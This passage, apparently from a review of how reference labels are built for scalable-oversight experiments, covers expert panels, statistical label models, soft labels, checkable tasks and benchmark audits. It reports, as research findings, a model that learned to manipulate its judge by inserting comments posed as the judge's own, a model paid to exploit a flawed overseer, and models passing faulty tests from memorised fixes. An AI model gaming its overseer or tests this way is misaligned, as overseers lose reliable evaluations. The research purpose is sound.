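Researchers now use panels to produce the reference answers for scoring language models. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026) tested how well ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini classified advanced gum disease. Two specialists independently classified 105 patients from complete charts and X-rays and agreed on 93. They settled five of the other 12 through discussion, and a more experienced specialist decided the remaining seven.

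This specialist's institution did not have permission to see the patients' records, so the specialist read only the written summaries given to the models. The specialist therefore decided the hardest cases with less evidence than the two people who had disagreed about them. If a summary omitted an important detail, it could mislead the specialist and the models in the same way. All three models matched the specialist's verdict in all seven cases, but this agreement doesn't show whether the summaries made the answers clear or everyone made the same mistake. An oversight experiment would have a similar weakness if the deciding expert read only the transcript of a debate.

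The researchers checked how much this mattered by removing the seven cases, and the models' kappas for disease stage fell by at most 0.04. They fell further when either original specialist's independent answers replaced the panel's verdicts. ChatGPT's kappa dropped from 0.98 to 0.87 with one specialist and 0.89 with the other, and the other models' scores dropped by roughly 0.1, leaving the ranking unchanged. The models' closer agreement with the panel than with either of its members is only weak evidence that adjudication removed individual mistakes, because seven of the 12 disputed verdicts came from someone who had read the same summaries as the models.

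Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had a more difficult labeling task in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*. They prepared 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors may treat for many years. Some answers required a single document, while others required working through years of records and deciding whether a patient was eligible for a therapy. Two oncologists answered each question independently and agreed on 326 of the 500.

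For each dispute, a senior haematologist reviewed both answers, the supporting documents and any comments side by side, and could choose either answer or write a new one. This produced labels for another 143 questions. The researchers excluded the remaining 31 because either both oncologists or the haematologist declined to answer.

The haematologist also classified the 143 disputes. In 39%, the two answers meant the same thing. In 36%, one oncologist had made a mistake or omission that would not affect treatment. Only 8% involved different conclusions that would affect treatment, and 7% came from an ambiguous question or record. These figures fit the view that most disagreement has little to do with deep differences of opinion. But the haematologist had also drafted the questions, so may have been slow to recognise ambiguity in them.

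Later evidence makes this concern more serious. The same haematologist examined the 115 cases in which the AI system's answer differed from the label. Of these, 11 were mistakes in the label and 39 were acceptable or ambiguous answers. At least 2.3% of the 469 labels were therefore still wrong after adjudication. If the 39 questions also had more than one defensible answer, at least 10.7% of the labels were faulty. The true figure could be higher, because the review did not cover the 354 questions on which the system matched the label. An independent rater repeated the classification without seeing the original and agreed with it at a kappa of 0.67, so the exact counts depend somewhat on the rater.

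### Deference to senior members

A panel may agree because its junior members give way to a senior colleague. Bertens and colleagues note that members of a group influence one another for better or worse. In the myeloma study, the procedure itself gave the haematologist the final decision, and 30% of the final labels depended on that judgement. The two oncologists provided useful evidence but could not overrule a mistake by the haematologist.

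Anonymous rounds are the usual answer to this problem. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' identities to prevent a "dominant voice in the room" from deciding the outcome. In one case, two of three radiologists initially thought a heart was of normal size. The third measured its width against the chest's, and the other two changed their minds because they could check the evidence. Defenders of panels hope that a reader in the minority will be able to persuade the others in this way.

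Krause and colleagues' specialists, who talked face to face, also overturned the majority vote on 113 images, usually because they decided that the disease was worse than most of them had first thought. However, a forceful specialist could have persuaded two colleagues to abandon a correct answer. Hiding names does not entirely remove this risk, since a confident writer can be persuasive even when anonymous.

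Researchers can check for deference by keeping each panelist's first answer. If the final label matches the same panelist's first answer in nearly every dispute, the panel has added little to that person's opinion. Researchers can then ask an outside expert, who isn't told who held which view, to decide a sample of the disputes.

### The cost of a panel

Adjudication takes far more expert time than voting. Krause and colleagues reply that researchers need it for only a small part of their data. They used existing grades for about 1.67 million training images and adjudicated a separate set of 3,737 to guide the model's design. This was enough to improve the model substantially.

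Oversight experiments usually need only hundreds of labels, which makes a panel even more affordable. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, three experts who each spend 15 minutes on a question cost $75. If they dispute 40% of the questions and discuss each one for another 15 minutes, the discussion adds an average of $30 per question. Labeling 500 questions would cost about $52,500, not including writing them. Having a separate panel label 50 of them would add roughly $5,000 and show how much the labels depend on the choice of experts.

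Some ways of saving money undermine the result. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the regular graders of eye images in a national screening programme. If the algorithm and the human grader agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication, the researchers used their grade as the reference standard. The algorithm could not be marked wrong on those images, even if it had made the same mistake as the grader. An oversight experiment would repeat this error if the panel reviewed only the questions on which the judge's verdict differed from the original label. The panel would correct wrong labels that had counted against the judge, but would miss any that a persuasive debater had led the judge to accept. To avoid this, researchers can have the panel settle every label before the experiment starts or, if they can't afford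 that, review a random sample of the questions on which the judge and the label agree.

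## The view that disagreement should be recorded

Two competent panels can reach opposite verdicts, and a dataset that stores only one verdict leaves out the disagreement. Some researchers would therefore keep every expert's answer and combine the answers into a soft label, such as 70% yes and 30% no.

Some think every question has one true answer, which each expert reports correctly only some of the time. For them, a soft label estimates how likely an answer is to be true. A 70% chance that a nodule is malignant should move towards 0% or 100% with better evidence. Others think some questions have no single right answer. If 70% of physicians would operate on a frail patient, asking more physicians makes the figure more precise but gives no reason to expect it to approach 100%.

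### Weighing experts by their accuracy

A majority vote counts all experts equally, even if some are much more accurate than others. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time and says yes, while the other two are each right 70% of the time and say no. Assume that they err independently and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

If the true answer is yes, the chance of getting these three responses is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. If yes and no are equally common among similar questions, the probability of yes is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or about 62%, so the majority is more likely wrong than right. If fewer than about 38% of similar questions have the answer yes, the majority is more likely to be right.

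Experts may also make one kind of mistake more often than another. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators choose a category that has only an 11% chance of being right. The category contains 20% of the items, and the two annotators wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of the items that belong elsewhere. A biased annotator can still be useful, because researchers can correct for a bias they know about. Someone who chooses the same category 90% of the time regardless of the item provides no information, so the calculation gives their answers no weight.

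### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

These calculations need each expert's error rates, which are hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
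2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each expert makes each kind of mistake and how common each answer is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each answer to every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the three experts in the example answer 1,000 questions. On average, they all agree on 450. The best expert disagrees with both of the others on 130, and each of the other two disagrees with both colleagues on 210. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each expert is equally accurate on both.

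| Round | Estimated accuracy of the best expert | Estimated accuracy of each of the others | Chance that the best expert is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 79.0% | 32% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 74.4% | 41% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 72.8% | 45% |
| 7 | 86.6% | 71.4% | 51% |
| Final | 90.0% | 70.0% | 62% |

The first round takes the majority vote as the truth, so it underrates the best expert and overrates the others. The method starts to favour the best expert over the other two only in the seventh round, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure". It can identify the best expert because that expert agrees with each colleague on 66% of the questions, while the colleagues agree with each other on only 58%. If all three err independently, the expert who agrees most with the others must be the most accurate.

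The method needs each expert to answer many questions. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) warn in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the standard version often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. The answer of an expert with an estimated error rate of 0 would outweigh those of any number of colleagues. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

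Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on a task in which up to 25 online workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability of being right, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the probabilities came from the method itself, so they can be trusted only to the extent that raters err independently, as the method assumes.

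### Two tests in two populations

Researchers often have only two experts, which is too few for this method. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, but the shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. The method has to estimate five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people who have the disease.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, add a second population where the disease has a different prevalence. This provides three more figures and one more unknown, making six of each, so the equations can have a solution. The tests must have the same error rates in both populations, and their errors must be independent given the patient's true condition. Researchers must also assume that the tests are better than chance, because the same results would fit two tests that were usually wrong.

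Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used one population from a school district, with an estimated disease rate of 2.7%, and another from a sanatorium, with an estimated rate of 71.7%. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The close match supports the method, although it checks only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter recommend using tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example falls short of this because both skin tests could miss a patient whose skin does not react.

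An oversight experiment could use the same idea by having two experts mark answers from a weak AI model and a strong one. The two sets would serve as the two populations, because they contain different shares of correct answers. But each expert would have to be equally accurate on both sets, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Why shared errors defeat both methods

Both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they fail when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose the two weaker experts in the earlier example trained together and now give the same answer to every question. They are still right only 70% of the time, and they agree with the best expert on 66% of the questions. Dawid and Skene's method would rate the weaker experts as 100% accurate and the best expert as 66% accurate. More questions would not help, because two perfect experts and a colleague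 who was right 66% of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" if errors are not independent. It recommends justifying any assumption about shared errors with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how each test works. For expert labels, this would mean finding out where the experts trained and what evidence they used.

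Experts who have never met can make the same errors because some questions are harder than others. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to miss the same difficult ones.

### Scoring AI systems on uncertain diagnoses

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this uncertainty matters for AI systems that identify skin conditions. Dermatologists looked at photographs and ranked the likely diagnoses from a list of 419 conditions. Earlier work had combined the rankings and taken the top condition as the label.

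Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 soft labels for each case, all plausible given the dermatologists' rankings. They calculated for what share of these labels an AI system's three suggestions included the most likely condition. In one case, the dermatologists mainly suspected either haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two AI systems suggested haemangioma, but only one also suggested melanoma. If haemangioma were the only label, both systems would count as correct. Under this scoring, the system that omitted melanoma scored 70%, and the other scored 100%.

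At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about the top condition. An AI system's overall accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible labels the researchers used, and the old method typically overestimated it. A related paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), found a similar problem with systems that list several possible diagnoses. Researchers used voted labels to set the length of the lists so that they would include the right condition 72% of the time. When checked against the experts' own annotations, the lists fell short of that target by an average of 10%.

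The new scores also depend on choices that researchers cannot settle from the data. With a different statistical model, the system that omitted melanoma scored 52% instead of 70%. Researchers must also decide how much to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues had no reliable way to choose a level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels.

### Using agreed cases to settle disputed ones

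Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, let software settle the disputes. They start with two imperfect measurements and assume that most cases on which these agree have the right label. If each measurement is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, the error rate among agreed cases is

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²) ≈ 3%

Five different machine-learning programs learn from the agreed cases, using other information about each patient, and then vote on the disputed ones.

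Gutierrez and Papa tested this on 569 breast tumours with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. They made two copies of the labels and randomly changed 15% of each. EBLA raised label accuracy from 85% to 97%. This is strong evidence that the method can remove random, independent errors, but the test included no shared errors.

Gutierrez and Papa then applied EBLA to 281 assessments of breathlessness in 45 patients on ventilators who could not communicate. A new measure of breathing effort had agreed with an observer's rating in 81% of the assessments. After EBLA, its accuracy appeared to be 86%, but nobody knew the patients' true state, so this figure comes from comparing the measure with EBLA's own labels. The accuracy also could not have fallen, because EBLA left the agreed cases unchanged and each disputed case either still counted as an error for the new measure or now counted as correct.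 They therefore recommend EBLA for checking how much a result depends on errors in the reference standard, and advise reporting the original analysis too.

In an oversight experiment, the programs would need useful information about each question beyond the experts' answers. The questions the experts dispute may also differ from the ones they agree on in ways the programs could not have learned.

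### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates an AI model's accuracy from the answers that specialists rule out. Each possible answer belongs to one specialist's field. Researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says no, the researchers record the answer belonging to that field as ruled out.

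A model that answers correctly never chooses the ruled-out answer. A model that answers incorrectly chooses it one time in K − 1, on average. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer on 90% of questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. At that accuracy, researchers need about 386 ruled-out answers to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels. In a test with 120 GPQA questions, the estimate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with ruled-out answers and 4 with ordinary labels. Combining ordinary labels with a larger set of ruled-out answers lowered the standard deviation to about 3 points.

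However, the experiments generated the ruled-out answers from existing labels, so they did not test how often specialists rule out a correct answer. If 2% of the ruled-out answers were actually correct, an AI model that is right 90% of the time would have an estimated accuracy of only about 85% on questions with four options, because the formula triples the effect of every error. The method also cannot work when the right answer itself is ambiguous, according to the paper itself.

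### Questions with several defensible answers

All of these methods are meant to find one true answer when experts disagree. Language researchers who doubt that such an answer always exists often call the disagreement "human label variation", to avoid implying that every difference is an error.

In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue for recording disagreement, using judgements about chatbot safety. They studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A large, diverse group of crowd workers judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation against 16 safety criteria, as did trust and safety experts, whose labels usually serve as ground truth. Disagreements between the two groups varied with the topic and the kind of harm.

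Wang and colleagues argue that these differences reflect two kinds of expertise. The experts know the company's policies, while crowd workers know from their own lives what people like them find harmful. Forcing the groups to agree would not make the labels more correct, and marking crowd workers as wrong whenever they differ from the experts would lose the crowd workers' knowledge.

But some of the evidence cited for this view fits the idea of a single truth just as well. In one earlier study, community members recognised gang-related objects in Twitter images that specially trained social work students had missed. Whether an object is gang-related has one right answer, so the example suggests that the researchers had chosen the wrong experts.

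Disagreement that persists among many raters doesn't prove that there are several right answers either. Stutz and colleagues also examined CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in which about 50 people had labeled each test image. On 178 images, the annotators disagreed enough to leave the label less than 99% certain. With so many raters, the disagreement probably comes from the images rather than from a few careless people. But an image can be hard to label and still have one right answer, as when a photograph of a cat is blurry.

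A better question is whether any evidence, such as a biopsy, could settle the dispute. Even the accepted tests sometimes conflict. In endometriosis, for example, scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often point to different conclusions. *The problem with the ‘truth’* discusses this disease and proposes soft labels that record both the distribution of radiologists' opinions and the disagreements between tests.

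Researchers can sometimes get a single answer by changing the question. Experts may disagree about whether a reply is safe but often agree about whether it breaks the company's policy. The question "What share of physicians would operate?" also has one right answer, and a soft label based on enough physicians estimates it well.

### Scoring an oversight method against soft labels

The simplest way to score a judge against a soft label is to give partial credit. If the soft label is 60% yes, a judge who says yes earns 0.6 points and one who says no earns 0.4.

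If judges state how confident they are, researchers can instead score them by the squared difference between their confidence and the soft label, where a lower score is better. Suppose one judge gives yes a 95% chance and another gives it 60%. If the label is a fixed yes, the confident judge does much better, scoring 0.0025 to the cautious judge's 0.16. If the soft label is 60% yes, the cautious judge does better, scoring 0 to the confident judge's 0.1225.

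Recording disagreement changes what counts as a good debate. When 60% of experts favour yes, neither debater is simply the honest one. A successful debate would leave the judge about 60% confident in yes, and one that left the judge certain of either answer would have misled them about expert opinion.

Researchers can also keep a single label for each question and report results separately by level of agreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, based on a study of chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled. The answers of three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when the first five had agreed almost completely, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

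This drop does not show that the three radiologists were bad at reading difficult X-rays. If 60% of radiologists give the majority answer, another radiologist from the same population will match it about 60% of the time. A coin toss would match it 50% of the time, so it is hard to tell an expert from someone guessing on these cases. When the radiologists looked for medical devices such as tubes, their F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, was 0.98 on X-rays with near-complete agreement and 0.72 on the most disputed ones. The AI models scored about 0.76 on both, so they seemed far worse than the radiologists on the first group and slightly better on the second.

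Soft labels have a more serious weakness when a judge may know more than the experts, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to prepare for. Partial credit can rank a perfect judge below one who follows expert opinion. Suppose 100 questions each have a soft label of 62% yes, and yes is the true answer to 62 of them. A judge who follows the experts and always says yes averages 0.62. A perfect judge says yes to 62 questions and no to 38, and averages only 0.62² + 0.38², or about 0.53. A fixed label of yes on every question would penalize the perfect judge even more, with an average of 0.62 against 1 for the judge who always says yes.

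### Telling mistakes from real variation

Critics object that soft labels can treat a common mistake as partly true. If four in ten raters believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a soft label based on their answers gives Philadelphia 40%. A judge who is persuaded of this falsehood by a debater would then score 0.4 points. Adding more raters would make the 40% more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

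Dawid and Skene's method may reduce this problem if the people who choose Philadelphia also make many other mistakes, but it will not help if otherwise reliable raters share the misconception. On questions with several defensible answers, the method can do harm by treating people with an unusual but reasonable view as inaccurate and giving their answers less weight.

Having annotators explain their labels and then check the explanations, as in VariErr NLI, could help separate mistakes from genuine disagreement. An annotator who chose Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania might look for a reason and realise that they had confused the state's largest city with its capital. Two physicians who disagree about surgery could both give reasons that still seem valid when checked. A soft label could then include only the answers with a sound explanation.

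Asking experts to explain their answers works best for catching slips, which people tend to notice while explaining. Someone with a firm misconception may give a confident explanation and approve it again later, and colleagues with the same misconception may approve it too. Explanations also take expert time. Researchers could save some of it by asking for explanations only on disputed questions, but they would then miss mistakes that the experts share.

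## The view that experiments should avoid questions of expert opinion

Filters, panels and soft labels all depend on what experts think. Some researchers prefer questions that a computer can settle, for example by running a program or checking a puzzle solution against a stored one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) made an objectively verifiable answer the first condition for its debate topics. Laypeople also had to know enough about a topic to hold some opinion beforehand, and the topics had to resemble situations in which people would need scalable oversight.

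Without such answers, researchers can mistake a failure for a success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model had learned to manipulate the judge, for example by adding comments as if the judge had written them. With debate, in which a critic attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

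### Answers built into the task

The simplest checkable tasks have one exact answer. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, a solution is right only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. For programming tasks, researchers run tests on the submitted code and accept it if it passes them all.

A question whose answer is certain can still make a poor debate. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots in which people who could not program decided which of two outputs a function would produce. Running the function shows which output is correct, but the researchers dropped the project, mainly because the language models they used were too bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

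Researchers can get a plausible wrong answer by planting an error in a correct solution. They then know that the solution is wrong and where the error is.

### A deliberately flawed overseer

Researchers can also build the weakness into the supervisor, as some have done with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees some good words and some bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words closest in meaning to the clue, and the game ends when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guessed, which a computer can calculate exactly.

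A reference overseer, which takes the place of the experts in sandwiching, scores every clue correctly. The flawed overseer has a known weakness, such as ignoring some of the bad words, so it overrates risky clues. Researchers train the model on the flawed overseer's scores and use the reference overseer to see how far the model exploits the weakness. They can also pay the model to exploit it, with the reward

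R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ)

Here Rₒ is the flawed overseer's score, Rᵣ is the reference overseer's score, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0.5, a clue earns 3 points if both overseers score it 3, but 4 points if the flawed overseer scores it 3 and the reference overseer scores it 1. If the model still gives good clues under this incentive, the oversight method is probably robust.

This design needs no experts, and researchers can repeat it with many different flaws, but they choose those flaws themselves. A critic that points out dangerous words will help an overseer programmed to ignore them, almost by definition. Human supervisors have weaknesses that nobody has listed, and a critic may not correct a bias in how people weigh an argument after hearing it.

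### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long written solutions to harder questions, some correct and some flawed, with notes on the errors.

| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in maths and science | GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution | The researchers reviewed each error and its location |
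| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions, mostly ones GPT-4 got wrong | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians answered each question and criticised GPT-4's reasoning |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Two models argued for both answers to each question | Two or three specialists reviewed every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and specialists made most of them subtler | Specialists checked the correct solution and marked the first error in the flawed one |
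| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted bugs in half of the programs | Two programmers judged each program, and a lecturer settled 32 disputed cases |

Some of these datasets still depend heavily on opinion. The two programmers agreed on 96.6% of the programs, but the two clinicians chose the same answer to only 60.8% of the medical questions, despite spending a median of 29 minutes on each. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions on which neither clinician gave the exam's official answer. Their agreement figures imply that the clinicians gave the same answer to about 79 of the 97. In some of these cases, the official answer may have been wrong or reflected American rather than British practice.

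GPT-4's answers may also have influenced the clinicians, who could read them while choosing their own. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, while their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The warning made no clear difference to the others. Experts who label a model's work may therefore need to give their own answers before reading the model's.

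Even a formal check can reflect only one side of a dispute between experts. The Lojban questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and a parser had confirmed the answers. One reviewer still objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both sentences in each broke rules whose status Lojban speakers dispute.

### Why the location of an error matters

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but found the error the experts had marked in only 41%. For at least a third of the flawed solutions, it reached the right verdict without finding that error. This doesn't show up in scores based only on verdicts. By that measure, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, even though they found the marked error in 65% and 62% of the flawed solutions.

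This matters for debate because a judge who accepts bad objections to wrong answers rewards debaters for inventing them. If the errors are marked, researchers can check whether the winning debater found a real one. In pilot debates on maths, Elasky and colleagues saw the limits of grading only the final answer. In one debate, the answer was right, but the critic had accepted an unproven step that the whole solution depended on. They left such problems out of their main experiments.

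However, locating an error takes more judgement than giving a verdict. Recchia and colleagues showed a language model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the dataset 93% of the time on Modified TheoremQA but only 74% on GPQA Diamond Plus. When an explanation reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the two programmers' accounts of the flaw matched in only 26% of cases, partly because often only one of them had noticed a flaw.

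### Outcomes in place of opinions

Doctors can sometimes replace opinion with a more decisive test, such as a biopsy of a lung nodule, or with a later outcome, such as whether the nodule grows over several years. Researchers who use such results as the reference standard can measure how often radiologists were right instead of assuming it. An oversight experiment could then compare non-experts' accuracy with that of the experts.

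These standards have gaps because doctors rarely take biopsies from people who seem healthy. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a test detects 80 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one. The biopsies confirm the 80 detected cancers and reveal 2 of the 20 missed ones, so the test appears to detect 98% of cancers instead of 80%.

Follow-up can cover the remaining patients, but a cancer that appears after three years may not have existed at the time of the scan. Treatment can also prevent the outcome. If a patient takes a drug and never has the heart attack that a doctor predicted, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Biopsies also involve some opinion, since a pathologist has to interpret the sample.

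An outcome also doesn't show whether a decision was sensible. If a frail 80-year-old dies during an operation, operating may still have been reasonable on the evidence available beforehand. Outcomes are therefore better for labeling questions about diagnosis than questions about treatment.

### When the check is wrong

A programming test can replace an expert only if the test is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often the tests in one widely used set are wrong. In SWE-bench, a model reads a description of a real problem in open-source software and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests written for the original human fix determine whether the model succeeded. For the Verified version, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of these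 were flawed, partly because the software's maintainers had accepted the original fixes.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of them, or about 82, had material defects. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since a strong model is more likely to fail faulty problems. But even if every unaudited problem is sound, those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

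A test can reject a correct program by checking for something the problem description doesn't include. In one case, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program expects. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name used in the original fix but not in the description. A correct program that used another name failed before the tests could check its output. The tests required such implementation details in 35.5% of the audited problems.

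In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs, so a model that fixed only the described bug would fail. In another benchmark, BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found a stranger test that required three files in one folder to have the same name.

Models can still pass faulty tests if they remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

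OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks that are too easy to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

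The best model passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the problem the engineers named most often. In an oversight experiment that used such a test, a judge would be scored as right for accepting bad work.

These audits reintroduce expert opinion, because someone has to decide whether a requirement was reasonable to infer. But once researchers have repaired a test, anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. Their repairs raised the measured accuracy of AI judges by 20 to 25 percentage points.

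### Whether the results carry over

Critics object that people mainly need oversight for tasks that a computer can't check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that it becomes harder for automatic checks to capture everything that matters as tasks become broader, and that many tasks have subjective or vague descriptions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check an answer, "powerful but domain-limited" because it does not cover tasks with informal or partial specifications.

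Tests leave out a lot even in programming. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes to their projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. But the maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Their reviews covered more of what makes code good than the tests did, but were much less consistent.

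Debate may also work better when the judge can check the arguments. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can trace what happens, but the judge has no comparable way to check a critic's claim that a surgeon has underestimated the risk to a frail patient. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges in such areas may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. They say the most critical open question about their results is whether they transfer to tasks without verifiable answers.

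Defenders of checkable tasks reply that researchers can't generalize from a result they can't interpret. Suppose debate makes non-experts agree more often with a panel of physicians. Unless researchers can determine the correct answers independently of the panel, they can't tell whether the non-experts understood the cases better or the debaters persuaded them of mistakes that the physicians share.

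This is a good reason to start with checkable tasks, but experiments should also go beyond them. There is little reason to trust judges with claims that nobody can check if they accept false claims about a program that anyone can run, but if they do well, the method has worked only under favourable conditions. Medical cases with a biopsy result would be a harder test, because the judge would have to weigh uncertain evidence while the researchers had an answer that did not come from a vote among experts. In policy and research, a comparable answer may take years, and some questions will never have one.

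## How often labels made by experts are wrong

How carefully researchers need to label a dataset depends on how many of its labels would otherwise be wrong. If 2% would be wrong, dropping the questions that experts dispute is probably enough, but at 20% a panel or a set of checkable tasks is easier to justify. The four views rest partly on different guesses about this error rate, and the published estimates are consistent with all of them. Estimates for a single mathematics benchmark have ranged from 5% to 42%.

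Some confusion comes from treating a disagreement rate (the share of questions on which experts differ) as an error rate (the share of labels that are wrong).

### What disagreement shows about error

If a question has one right answer and two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. If two radiologists disagree on 20% of scans, their average error rate is at least 10%. They might make the same number of mistakes, or one might be right every time and the other wrong on 20% of scans.

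Experts who rarely disagree can still often be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. If the two radiologists both misread another 15% of the scans in the same way, they would still disagree on 20%, but their average error rate would be 25%.

Experts can also disagree without anyone being wrong, if a question has several defensible answers. A disagreement rate therefore combines wrong labels, unclear questions and checkers' mistakes. To separate these, researchers need evidence other than another opinion, such as a proof or a later outcome, and few studies have it.

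### Breast biopsies

Pathologists can disagree even about a biopsy. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measured how often 115 practising pathologists in the United States agreed with a panel of three internationally recognised specialists. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 of 240 cases, with one slide per case. The specialists diagnosed every case independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

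The diagnoses, from least to most severe, are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, a preinvasive disease of the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

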